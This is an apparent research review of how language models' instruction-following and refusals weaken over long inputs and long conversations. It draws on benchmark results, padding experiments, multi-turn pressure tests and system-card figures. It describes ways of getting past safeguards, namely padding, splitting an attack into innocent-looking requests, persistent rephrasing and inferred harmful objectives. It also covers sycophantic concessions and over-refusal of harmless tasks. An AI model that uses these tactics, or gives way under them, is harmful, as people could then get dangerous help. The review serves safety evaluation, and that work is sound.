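Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how a prompt's influence fades as more text follows it. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same text, and compared the model's internal activations along that text, where any remaining difference must come from the prompts. In trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference shrank roughly as a power of the distance from the prompt, with an exponent of about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At those rates, a tenfold increase in distance leaves between a fifth and just over a quarter of the prompt's influence. The measurements covered at most about 2,000 tokens, so they can't be reliably extrapolated to a million.

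Xiang's setup also removes traces of the instructions that would help a model follow them in ordinary use. The shared text came from Wikipedia articles, whereas a model normally writes its own replies, which reflect its instructions. For instance, the language of the prompt remained recognisable from what the models wrote freely. Each French sentence a model writes reinforces an instruction to answer in French, but a prohibition probably gets no such reinforcement, because a model that obeys "do not mention the merger" writes nothing that shows the rule exists.

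### Does length hurt when the model can find everything?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that models often use a relevant passage less well in a long text than in a short one, even when they can find it. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, split each into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. To check retrieval, they separately asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

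The researchers then removed possible causes one at a time. The essays used as filler might have distracted the model, so they used blank spaces instead, and accuracy still fell by at least 7% on every task for both open models they tested. The distance between the evidence and the question might also have caused the drop, so they moved the spaces in front of the evidence, placing it right beside the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20%. Finally, they blocked attention to the filler, so that the model could see only the evidence and the question, with a gap of 30,000 positions between them. Accuracy then fell by 7.9 to 50 percentage points.

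Liu's study gives a reason to doubt that the last experiment is decisive. In the secret-code task, blocking attention to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered the model's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Training never includes thousands of consecutive empty positions, and the model may be reacting to that. Blank spaces have a similar problem. On general-knowledge questions at about 4,000 tokens, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text and 36.0% with spaces.

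This objection weakens the claim that length alone does harm. It doesn't account for the results with essays, which are ordinary text, and Liu did not test visible neutral text on general-knowledge questions beyond 4,000 tokens. Together, the results suggest that long inputs can impair a model's use of information it can easily find, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the filler and the model. Commercial models mostly lost less in Du and colleagues' tests with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on arithmetic problems and 1 on general knowledge, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on arithmetic, but the Claude model they tested lost 67.6 on general knowledge. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation check on these models, partly because the models sometimes refused, and all of them are now well behind the best available.

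Shortening the input restored much of the lost ability. Du and colleagues had the open model Mistral-7B first recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems at about 26,000 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. None of these tasks involved refusals or restrictions. If the finding carries over to those behaviours, checking that an agent can still quote its instructions after a long run would not establish that it still follows them.

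### The context as evidence

Added text can weaken other influences on a model's behaviour, but it can also push that behaviour in a direction of its own. A language model learns from a vast range of documents, and to predict the next word well it has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. A page of recipes makes another recipe likely, and a context full of curt replies makes another curt reply likely, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

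Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, describe it with Bayes' theorem. Suppose there are two ways of behaving, the usual one and an unusual one. Training fixes the prior odds between them, before the model has read anything. Each example in the context then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that example is under the unusual behaviour than under the usual one. After n equally informative examples with ratio r,

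odds for the unusual behaviour = prior odds × r^n

Suppose the prior odds are a million to one against the unusual behaviour, and each observation favours it by only 1.1 to 1. The odds become even when the number of observations, n, is large enough for 1.1^n to reach a million. That number is ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.1), or 145 after rounding up. If the prior odds are a billion to one against, it takes 218 observations.

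| Observations | Chance of the unusual behaviour, prior odds a million to one against | The same, a billion to one against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 | 0.0003% | 0.0000003% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.001% |
| 145 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 16% |
| 218 | 99.9% | 51% |

A tester who stopped at ten observations would find no flaws in either model, and would need millions of trials to detect any difference between them. The table also shows that a stronger prior helps only a little, because making the unusual behaviour a thousand times less likely at the outset raises the number of observations needed by only 50%.

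In the same formula, an example of good conduct has a ratio below 1 and lowers the odds of the unusual behaviour, so a long record of careful work should make further careful work more likely. An agent's own earlier mistakes also stay in its context and might count as evidence for more mistakes.

Real models do not add up evidence this efficiently. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, replicated an earlier finding that the effect of many in-context examples follows a power law in their number. In their version, the logarithm of the odds is

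b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the logarithm of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is a discount between 0 and 1. With no discount, this is the Bayesian formula again. With α = 0.5, the evidence grows only with the square root of N, and the million-to-one prior in the example above would hold out for about 21,000 observations instead of 145. The discount therefore matters enormously for any forecast, and testers have to estimate it from data for each model and behaviour.

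Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about their attitudes after reading up to 128 earlier answers typical of a personality they would not normally display. As the number of earlier answers grew, the models' own answers followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then switching rapidly, then levelling off. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the models' behaviour on data left out of the fitting.

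Arora and colleagues asked whether the start of such a curve can predict the rest, which is close to what a short safety test has to do. They trained small transformers on artificial data, fitted four formulas to the first 5% of each curve, and predicted the remaining 95%. The Bayesian formula had the smallest average error, about 5% of the mean value, compared with 6% for a simple power law and 8% and 11% for the other two. They also fitted the formulas to whole curves from seven real models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, and all four did about equally well. They conclude that language models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian reasoning, but do not claim to have proved that the models work that way.

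They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction and safety training. According to the fitted formula, this training lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the context could still bring the behaviour back. Experiments on their small transformers suggest that the effect depends on the kind and amount of training. Fine-tuning on good examples alone mainly shifted the prior, though larger amounts also changed what the models had learned about the unwanted behaviour. A method that contrasts good examples with bad ones changed this learning more.

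### Experiments that intervene inside the model

A formula can fit behaviour well and still be wrong about its cause. Liu's attention measure has this weakness, because Liu recorded attention and errors in the same runs without altering either. To show that a mechanism causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the mechanism and see whether the behaviour changes.

To counteract dilution, Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens, just large enough to keep their share of attention from shrinking. This stopped or reversed the fading of the prompt's influence. A milder bonus that grew with the logarithm of the distance made the models follow instructions more often, but they also began to repeat the instructions in their replies. In conversations of several turns, a constant bonus of the same average size worked just as well, so the benefit came from extra attention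 to the instruction, not from correcting for length. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

The evidence that position matters comes from more models. In a transformer that writes text from left to right, a token can draw only on what comes before it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports tests of 21 such models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models did worse when the answer options came before the passage, and the gap was larger for longer passages. When the passage came first, blocking the options' attention to it cut average accuracy by 26.8 points. When the options came first, replacing their internal representations with those from the passage-first order raised accuracy by 6.0 points, and repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2. These results establish that order matters and why, but they don't isolate the effect of distance.

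Bigelow and colleagues tested the Bayesian account with activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it runs. Steering adds a term, am, to their formula, where m is the strength of the steering and a is a constant, so it should act like a change in the prior odds. As predicted, steering towards a personality reduced the number of examples needed to bring it out, and steering away increased that number. The formula predicted the switching points with a correlation of 0.97. These results show that steering can shift the prior in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, at least for yes-or-no questions, but not that examples in the context act through the same internal route.

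The evidence on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in any of these studies, and on the commercial models that Du and colleagues tested comes only from the models' outputs. The intervention experiments measured instruction-following, reading comprehension and professed attitudes, but not whether a model refuses a harmful request.

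## Do models still refuse harmful requests inside long inputs?

A tester can check whether refusals persist in long inputs by adding harmless text to harmful requests with a known refusal rate, then counting the refusals again. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this with agents in *When Refusals Fail*, adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding.

Hadeliya and colleagues took their tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools and a harmful task, such as spreading disinformation or committing fraud. It also includes harmless tasks, which show whether the agent can still do the work. They used the easiest version of each task, which spells out the steps and names the first tool to call. They used a grading model to label refusals and a checklist to score how much of the task the agent completed in each run.

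The padding was random tokens, fiction, text related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. It came either before the task, like a record of earlier work, or after it, like material a user adds to a request. The main results are for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on harmless tasks |
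|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80%, to either 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped as the window filled | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the most tested |

The paper gives two figures for how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate falls. According to the abstract, it drops from about 80% to 10%, but according to the results section, it has halved by 200,000 tokens, which would leave it near 40%. The fall is large either way, but its size is uncertain by about 30 percentage points.

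The study's best evidence that refusals can persist comes from GPT-5, which kept refusing harmful requests with 150,000 tokens of padding, the most it could handle in this experiment. But Hadeliya and colleagues tested it on harmless tasks only up to 10,000 tokens, partly because of the cost, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5 could still do useful work on longer inputs.

GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction or related text than when it was random tokens, and it completed the fewest when the padding described other tasks. A test that uses only random tokens would therefore understate how much harm this model could do when a harmful request appears among ordinary documents.

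Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability faster when the padding came after the task, which put the instructions far from the point where the agent had to act. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a related result for tool-using models that read images as well as text. Repeating the original request and image before the model's final decision raised refusals in every model and on every benchmark. This doesn't prove that length caused the failures, because a reminder might also help in short inputs.

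### Refusal or confusion?

An agent completes a harmful task only if it agrees to do it and is able to. If r is the refusal rate and c is the average score on the tasks it doesn't refuse, then

harm score ≈ (1 − r) × c

This is approximate because AgentHarm also gives credit for steps that an agent completes before refusing. For GPT-4.1-nano, the score on harmless tasks can stand in for c. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 with 200,000 tokens of padding, which is about the threefold fall that Hadeliya and colleagues measured. If only the refusals had changed, the score would have been 0.48, and if only the ability had changed, 0.38. By this rough calculation, the loss of ability reduced the model's harmfulness more than the extra refusals did.

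Even the extra refusals may not reflect caution. A model that can no longer identify its task among 200,000 random tokens may well reply that it can't help, and a grader may count that as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Increasing caution would not explain why GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its ability continued to decline.

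Grok 4 Fast, by contrast, refused less often as inputs grew longer. This doesn't necessarily show a loss of caution, because by 200,000 tokens the model could no longer do even harmless tasks, and its scores on harmful tasks had collapsed as well. A falling refusal rate is dangerous when the model can still complete harmful tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a mild form of this with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, where it refused slightly less often and completed more of the harmful tasks.

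If a model is safe on long inputs only because it can't follow them, that protection disappears once a better model can. Developers are working to improve performance on long inputs, so a low harm score from a model that handles them poorly is weak evidence that its successors will be safe.

The same confusion can arise when the added text is readable. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents related to a question and puts them in the model's context. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five open models on harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The models received no documents, random harmless articles, articles on the same topic without the answer, or a set of documents that included the answer.

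All five models were safest with the random articles, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that a long context alone is not enough to make these models unsafe. But the random articles also made the models less able to answer. The models correctly answered between 6% and 26% of the harmful questions without documents, between 0.3% and 3.2% with random articles, and between 41% and 91% when the documents contained the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish a model that is unwilling to answer from one that can't find the answer, and only unwillingness protects against harm when the documents contain the answer.

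A tester can give the model matched harmless tasks to tell whether it avoided harm through good judgement or inability. *AgentBoundary* (2026) builds families of related tasks that use the same tools, some of which the agent should do and some of which it should refuse. If an agent also fails at the permitted tasks, its failure to do harm isn't evidence of good judgement. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when there was a clear safe way to finish the job. It classes 12.5% of outcomes as "incapable", meaning the agent avoided harm by abandoning the task or refusing unnecessarily.

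*RefusalBench*, which covers biological research prompts, uses Youden's J, the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses 40% of each scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the models tested, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) likewise concludes that agents can't be ranked by safety from how often they refuse. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 4% of its unsafe tasks but refused 17% of harmless ones.

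An agent can also refuse too late, after it has done part of a harmful task. For example, it might look up a victim's address and then decline to write the threatening letter. In Hadeliya and colleagues' experiment, a small share of refusals came after the agent had used at least one tool. This share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

### Does relevant text matter more than length?

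People who give a model a long document tend to ask about that document, so a harmful request is usually related to the text around it. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng et al., 2025) tests 16 models on 1,543 cases of this kind. Each case pairs web text on a sensitive subject with an instruction likely to draw an unsafe reply, such as a request to exaggerate a patient's mild fever for personal gain. The texts average 5,424 words. All 16 models gave safe replies less often with the document than with the instruction alone, and only the two Claude 3.5 models replied safely more than 55% of the time with the document.

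To separate the effect of content from that of length, Lu and colleagues replaced each document in 400 cases with either random words or an unrelated document of the same length. All four models they tested were least safe with the relevant document, though the difference was substantial for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and small for the two Llama 3.1 models. Random words and unrelated documents gave similar results.

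A further experiment varied the length of the relevant text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe once the input included 500 words of it, then changed little as more was added. The two Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. Length itself may explain the Llama models' decline, but the longer versions also contained more material on the subject, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

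Other experiments also found that relevant text affects some models much more than others. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, articles that were on topic but didn't contain the answer left three models about as safe as they were with no documents, or safer. Phi-4 became slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe. According to *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), eight of eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when given retrieved documents. The size of the change varied between models even when the documents were identical, so the documents' content can't fully explain it.

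### Harm that is stated and harm that the model must infer

AgentHarm tasks state their goal openly, but in a long input, a harmful purpose may become clear only when the reader combines several passages. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared these two situations in 15 models, using the same 100 harmful objectives for both.

The safety ratio is the share of replies that do not fully carry out the harmful objective, so confused and incomplete answers count as safe along with refusals.

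| Added context | Objective stated outright | Objective inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Models responded to stated requests almost as safely in long inputs as in short ones. More than half of the drop at 64,000 tokens came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55%. The other fourteen models averaged 97%, and none scored below 91%.

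Some of those safe replies may come from models that failed to detect the request. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmless objectives to check whether models could still identify them. When the objective was stated outright, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, succeeded 95% of the time with no added text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its 99% safety ratio for harmful requests stated outright at that length therefore probably includes some replies where it missed the request.

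A loss of ability can't explain the results for inferred objectives. The same model inferred at least 95% of the harmless objectives at every length, while its safety ratio for the harmful ones fell from 89% to 48%. Because the safety ratio counts confused responses as safe, any loss of ability would have raised it.

Fu and colleagues found that longer inputs reduced safety less than having to infer the harmful objective did. Having to infer the objective lowered the average safety ratio by 45 points before they added any text. Adding text lowered it by another 13 points, and nearly all of that drop occurred by 16,000 tokens. A short test that included inferred harm would have revealed most of the weakness.

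Two models clearly moved in the opposite direction. As the input grew from no added text to 64,000 tokens, the safety ratio for inferred objectives rose from 44% to 60% in Qwen3-Next and from 8% to 22% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models may have become more careful, or they may have become worse at working out the objective. Fu and colleagues ran the harmless comparison on three other models, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

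More reasoning helped most in long inputs. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, had a safety ratio for inferred objectives of 12% at its lowest reasoning setting, 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. With no added text, the ratios were 72%, 91% and 92%. Added text therefore lowered the ratio by 60 points at the lowest setting and 29 points at the highest, where the model's reasoning text was much longer.

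The reasoning text of gpt-oss-20b suggests that the improvement came from better recognition of harmful objectives. At 16,000 tokens, the model worked out the objective but failed to recognise it as harmful in 72.7% of replies at the lowest setting and 13.0% at the highest. This is a correlation, and Fu and colleagues note that better recognition may not be the only cause of the improvement.

Newer releases have since overtaken the models in this study, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in high-severity situations where the risk emerges from the wider context rather than from an explicit request. Developers are evidently working on the weakness Fu and colleagues found, but an average improvement over all such situations doesn't show how the model's behaviour changes with input length.

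### Does a short test pick out the safer model?

Models may still rank in the same order on safety even when their safety rates fall on long inputs. We can check this using the scores from Lu and colleagues, who tested each of their 16 models with and without the documents.

Among the eight closed models, which users can reach only through an online service, 25 of the 28 pairs had the same safety order on short instructions as with documents. Among the eight open models, only 15 of 28 pairs did, about what chance would produce. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was the second safest open model on short instructions, with 74.2% safe replies, but the second least safe with documents, at 13.4%. Across all 16 models, 95 of 120 pairs kept their order, mostly because the closed models tended to be safer than the open ones in both tests.

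The size of the drops should be treated with more caution than the rankings, because Lu and colleagues scored long cases more strictly than short ones. They tested each long case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. The short score required only one safe reply. If a model gives safe replies 90% of the time and its two replies are independent, both will be safe only 81% of the time, even if the document has no effect.

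Squaring the short scores therefore gives a rough idea of how much of the drop the stricter scoring rule could explain. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, squaring turns 89.9% into 80.8%, close to the 77.7% that Lu and colleagues measured, so the rule could account for most of the drop. For Llama 3.1 8B, it turns 74.2% into 55.1%, still far above the measured 13.4%, so the rule could account for less than a third of the drop.

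In Fu and colleagues' experiment, all 15 models scored 100% on short inputs with explicit requests, so that test would not have helped anyone choose between them. At 64,000 tokens, when the harmful objective had to be inferred, their safety ratios ranged from 6% to 78%. A short test with inferred objectives would have been more useful, because 76 of the 105 pairs of models kept the same order between the shortest and longest inputs. Some rankings still changed a lot. For example, gpt-oss-120b fell from first place to ninth.

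Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found that the models' safety ranking partly held when documents were added. Phi-4 was the safest of their five models with and without documents, and Llama 3.1 8B came second. Qwen-2.5-7B was third safest without documents but the least safe when the documents were relevant.

These comparisons suggest that a short test is a reasonable first filter when models differ widely, but a poor guide when they score about the same. A short test also predicts behaviour on long inputs better when it includes the same kind of harm. Different tests of the same model can also give different results. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, yet performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns.

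### Training on long examples

One explanation for these failures is that the training examples that teach models to refuse are short, while the long-document examples are harmless. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mixture of this kind. Safety examples made up 1.62% of the examples but only 0.18% of the tokens, while long-document questions made up 3.78% of the examples and 8.56% of the tokens. The average long-document example was therefore about 20 times as long as the average safety example.

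Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried training models on long safety examples. Their paper, *LongSafety*, is separate from Lu and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. They wrote about 17,000 examples, averaging 40,900 tokens, and built a multiple-choice test called LongSafetyBench. Each question typically has four options, which correspond to misunderstanding the task, failing to find the relevant information, noticing the danger but responding unsafely, and responding safely.

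These options let the test separate ability from safety. Before the extra training, Llama 3.1 8B identified the danger in 63% of the questions but chose the safe response in only 43%, so in 20% it identified the danger and still chose an unsafe response. However, picking a safe response from a list is easier than writing one, so the scores may overstate how safely the models would behave in use.

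Huang and colleagues also trained models on the same questions and answers without the long text, which shows how much of any improvement comes from length and how much from the questions. Every trained model in the table also received general examples of long-document tasks.

| Safety data used in training | Llama 3.1 8B, safe responses | Qwen2.5 7B, safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
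| HH-RLHF, an existing short dataset | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails, an existing short dataset | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| New questions without the long text | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| New questions with the long text | 54.5% | 63.7% |

The existing short datasets helped little, while the new questions helped much more. In both models, over 60% of the improvement remained when Huang and colleagues removed the long text. The long text added between four and five points, which is near the limit of what a 1,000-question test can detect, but both models did improve. Training on the right kinds of question seems to have mattered more than training on long inputs.

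Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and found that the benefit remained when they raised the test's input limit to 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the benefit extends to longer inputs. The questions averaged 41,900 tokens, and few can have been close to 128,000. At the original limit, the testers had cut text from the middle of questions that were too long, so raising the limit mostly restored that text.

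Safety training can also make models less useful for ordinary questions about long documents, because they refuse more harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. In one version, the average safety ratio for inferred objectives rose from 34% to 82%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41%. In the other, the safety ratio rose to 55% and refusals of harmless prompts rose to 36%.

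To save computation, some systems use a second network to compress long inputs into a short series of vectors, which the model reads in place of the text. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that this can remove most refusals. With one compression method, a Mistral model's refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 62.8% to 10.9%, and with another method, a later Mistral version's rate fell from 20.5% to 9.0%. Developers who compress inputs therefore have to test refusals on the compressed form, even if the model refuses reliably when it reads the full text.

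## Do safeguards hold through long conversations?

In a long conversation, much of the context is the model's own earlier replies, and the rest comes from a user who has read them. A user who is refused can rephrase the request, claim to be a nurse or simply ask again, and any concession in the model's replies stays in the context for the next attempt.

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. After the first week, the Bing team reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, and users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The team thought that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft then limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn, and cleared the context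 between sessions. The limits made little difference to most users, since according to Bing only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. They kept conversations short enough for the chatbot to behave well, but did not improve its behaviour in longer ones.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes a similar weakness in a more serious setting. It says that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The post doesn't say how often this happened.

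Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations. OpenAI based these on realistic scenarios and chose ones where a model was likely to fail. The post gives neither the number of turns nor a score for short versions of the same conversations, so the figure doesn't show how much reliability the models lost with length. The new version of GPT-5 scored 91% on a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The two sets contain different cases, so the lower score here doesn't mean that length helped. The grading is also uncertain by more than a few points, since clinicians who rated replies in this area agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

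OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it gives no starting rates. If the 50% means that the rate of safe responses rose by half, the old rate was at most 67%, because the new one can't exceed 100%. That is far below the 95% from the previous October, presumably because the new test was harder. Scores on different sets of deliberately difficult cases therefore can't be compared to show a trend, and OpenAI warns that such error rates don't represent ordinary use.

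The May 2026 update also covers risks that build up over several conversations. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can consult these "safety summaries" in a later chat. When a user spreads a harmful project over many chats, each one is too short to reveal it. Trajectory Labs, which tested Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, got useful pieces of a cyberattack from the model only by splitting the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, in one case across new conversations. When a request stated the objective, the safeguards blocked it. More history can therefore make a model safer if it reveals what the user wants.

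More recent tests give the simulated user a strategy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attackers that probe the model, read its answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted these attackers better than earlier models did, although the attackers were quite different from those in its training. However, OpenAI plots the success rate against the number of separate attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every one. This shows how well Astra resists repeated attacks, but not whether its replies become less safe as a conversation gets longer.

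Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allows a rough comparison between single requests and conversations. For the conversations, experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation counts as a success only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. These are the child safety results with and without the system prompt, which are the standing instructions Anthropic adds on its website, claude.ai.

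| Model | Single harmful requests, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 88% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 88% | 98% |

The extra chances to fail in a conversation explain little of the gap between conversations and single requests. If each reply were independently appropriate 99.9% of the time, 99% of ten-reply conversations would be appropriate throughout. For that figure to drop to 84%, the rate per reply would have to fall to about 98.3%. The rest of the gap could come from the user's tactics, a stricter grading standard or the accumulated conversation history, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

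The system prompt almost eliminated the gap, so if its influence faded as the conversations in these tests grew longer, it faded too little to matter much.

### Fifty-one replies under pressure

Salmani and Lewis measured how safety changes with each reply. They had one copy of a model act as the assistant and another act as a user told to keep pursuing a harmful goal. Both copies had the same weights, so the assistant never faced a more capable opponent. One opening prompt asked for medical advice that should come from a professional, such as dosing, and the other asked for dangerous information about building weapons. The simulated user relied on persistence rather than the usual jailbreak tricks, such as coded text or invented characters.

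Depth is a message's position after the opening prompt. The assistant writes the messages at odd depths, so depth 11 is its sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. Up to depth 11, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives for every message and graded all 2,048 branches for each starting seed. The number of branches doubles with every message, so for the long conversations they instead followed 2,500 single paths for each model and prompt.

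| Model and prompt | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each figure is the share of replies at that point in the conversation that the classifier Llama Guard labelled safe. Conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so the rate could rise again if models recovered. The decline therefore means that replies were much less likely to be safe by the fifty-first, not just that models had had more chances to fail.

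Most of the damage came early. The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by only another 16 to 23 points over the next 45 replies. A test with six replies would have exposed most of the weakness, though it would still have overestimated safety at depth 101. It would also have put the three models in the right order, since their ranking at depth 11 was the same as at depth 101 for both prompts. The first reply was a worse guide. On the medical prompt it put Llama ahead of gpt-oss-20b, and on the weapons prompt all three models scored 100%. (These rankings don't show which model is safest in general, because each model faced a copy of itself and some copies may be more persuasive than others.)

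Salmani and Lewis also ran the simulated user's messages through Llama Guard to check whether the assistant became less safe simply because the user got more aggressive. Early in the conversation, many of the user's messages were unsafe, while most of the assistant's replies were safe. The user's messages generally became safer later, and after depth 30 to 40 about half or more were safe for much of the conversation, but the assistant's replies didn't recover. If the assistant responded only to the latest message, milder messages should have led to safer replies, so something earlier in the context was probably affecting it.

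This argument rules out only one kind of pressure. "And what would the next step be?" is harmless by itself, but after ten messages about a weapon it is a request for more help with the weapon. Salmani and Lewis point out that a user can pursue the harmful goal indirectly with a message that passes the classifier. Their labels measure how openly harmful the user's messages are, and a skilled manipulator might become more effective by being less open.

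The study also can't separate the effect of length from that of persistence. Salmani and Lewis don't claim otherwise, and they describe the result as a loss of safety under sustained pressure. To isolate length, they would have needed conversations in which the harmful request arrived only after a hundred harmless messages.

The exact rates depend on two undisclosed prompts, three fairly small open models and one automatic judge. Another judge might be less likely to label general medical information or a half-hearted refusal as unsafe. Llama Guard may also be more likely to label a late reply unsafe because of the ugly conversation around it. Salmani and Lewis did an initial check, comparing its labels with and without the earlier messages, but left tests with other judges and human graders to later work. These limitations don't make a drop from 100% to 22% likely to be an artefact, but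 the figures can't serve as estimates for other requests or for the leading commercial models.

### Giving way to the user

One possible reason for the decline is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. Salmani and Lewis suggest that once a model has complied with part of a harmful request, its earlier reply makes further compliance more likely. They didn't test this directly.

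Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended. It was also slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. The reviewers didn't find these patterns pervasive, but Anthropic lists sustaining a safety judgement over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

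Common Sense Media (2025), an organisation that assesses technology for families, studied how chatbots respond to teenagers who want mental health support. It concluded that strong performance on single messages hid failures over several turns. It also criticised chatbots for validating whatever teenagers told them and for using the chat history to create a false therapeutic relationship. A lonely teenager who wants agreement may weaken a chatbot's safeguards as much as an adversary would, even without trying to get anything harmful.

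OpenAI has measured a closely related problem, emotional reliance. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. Training produced this improvement, but the score combines conversations of all lengths, so it doesn't show whether the model fails more often as a relationship continues.

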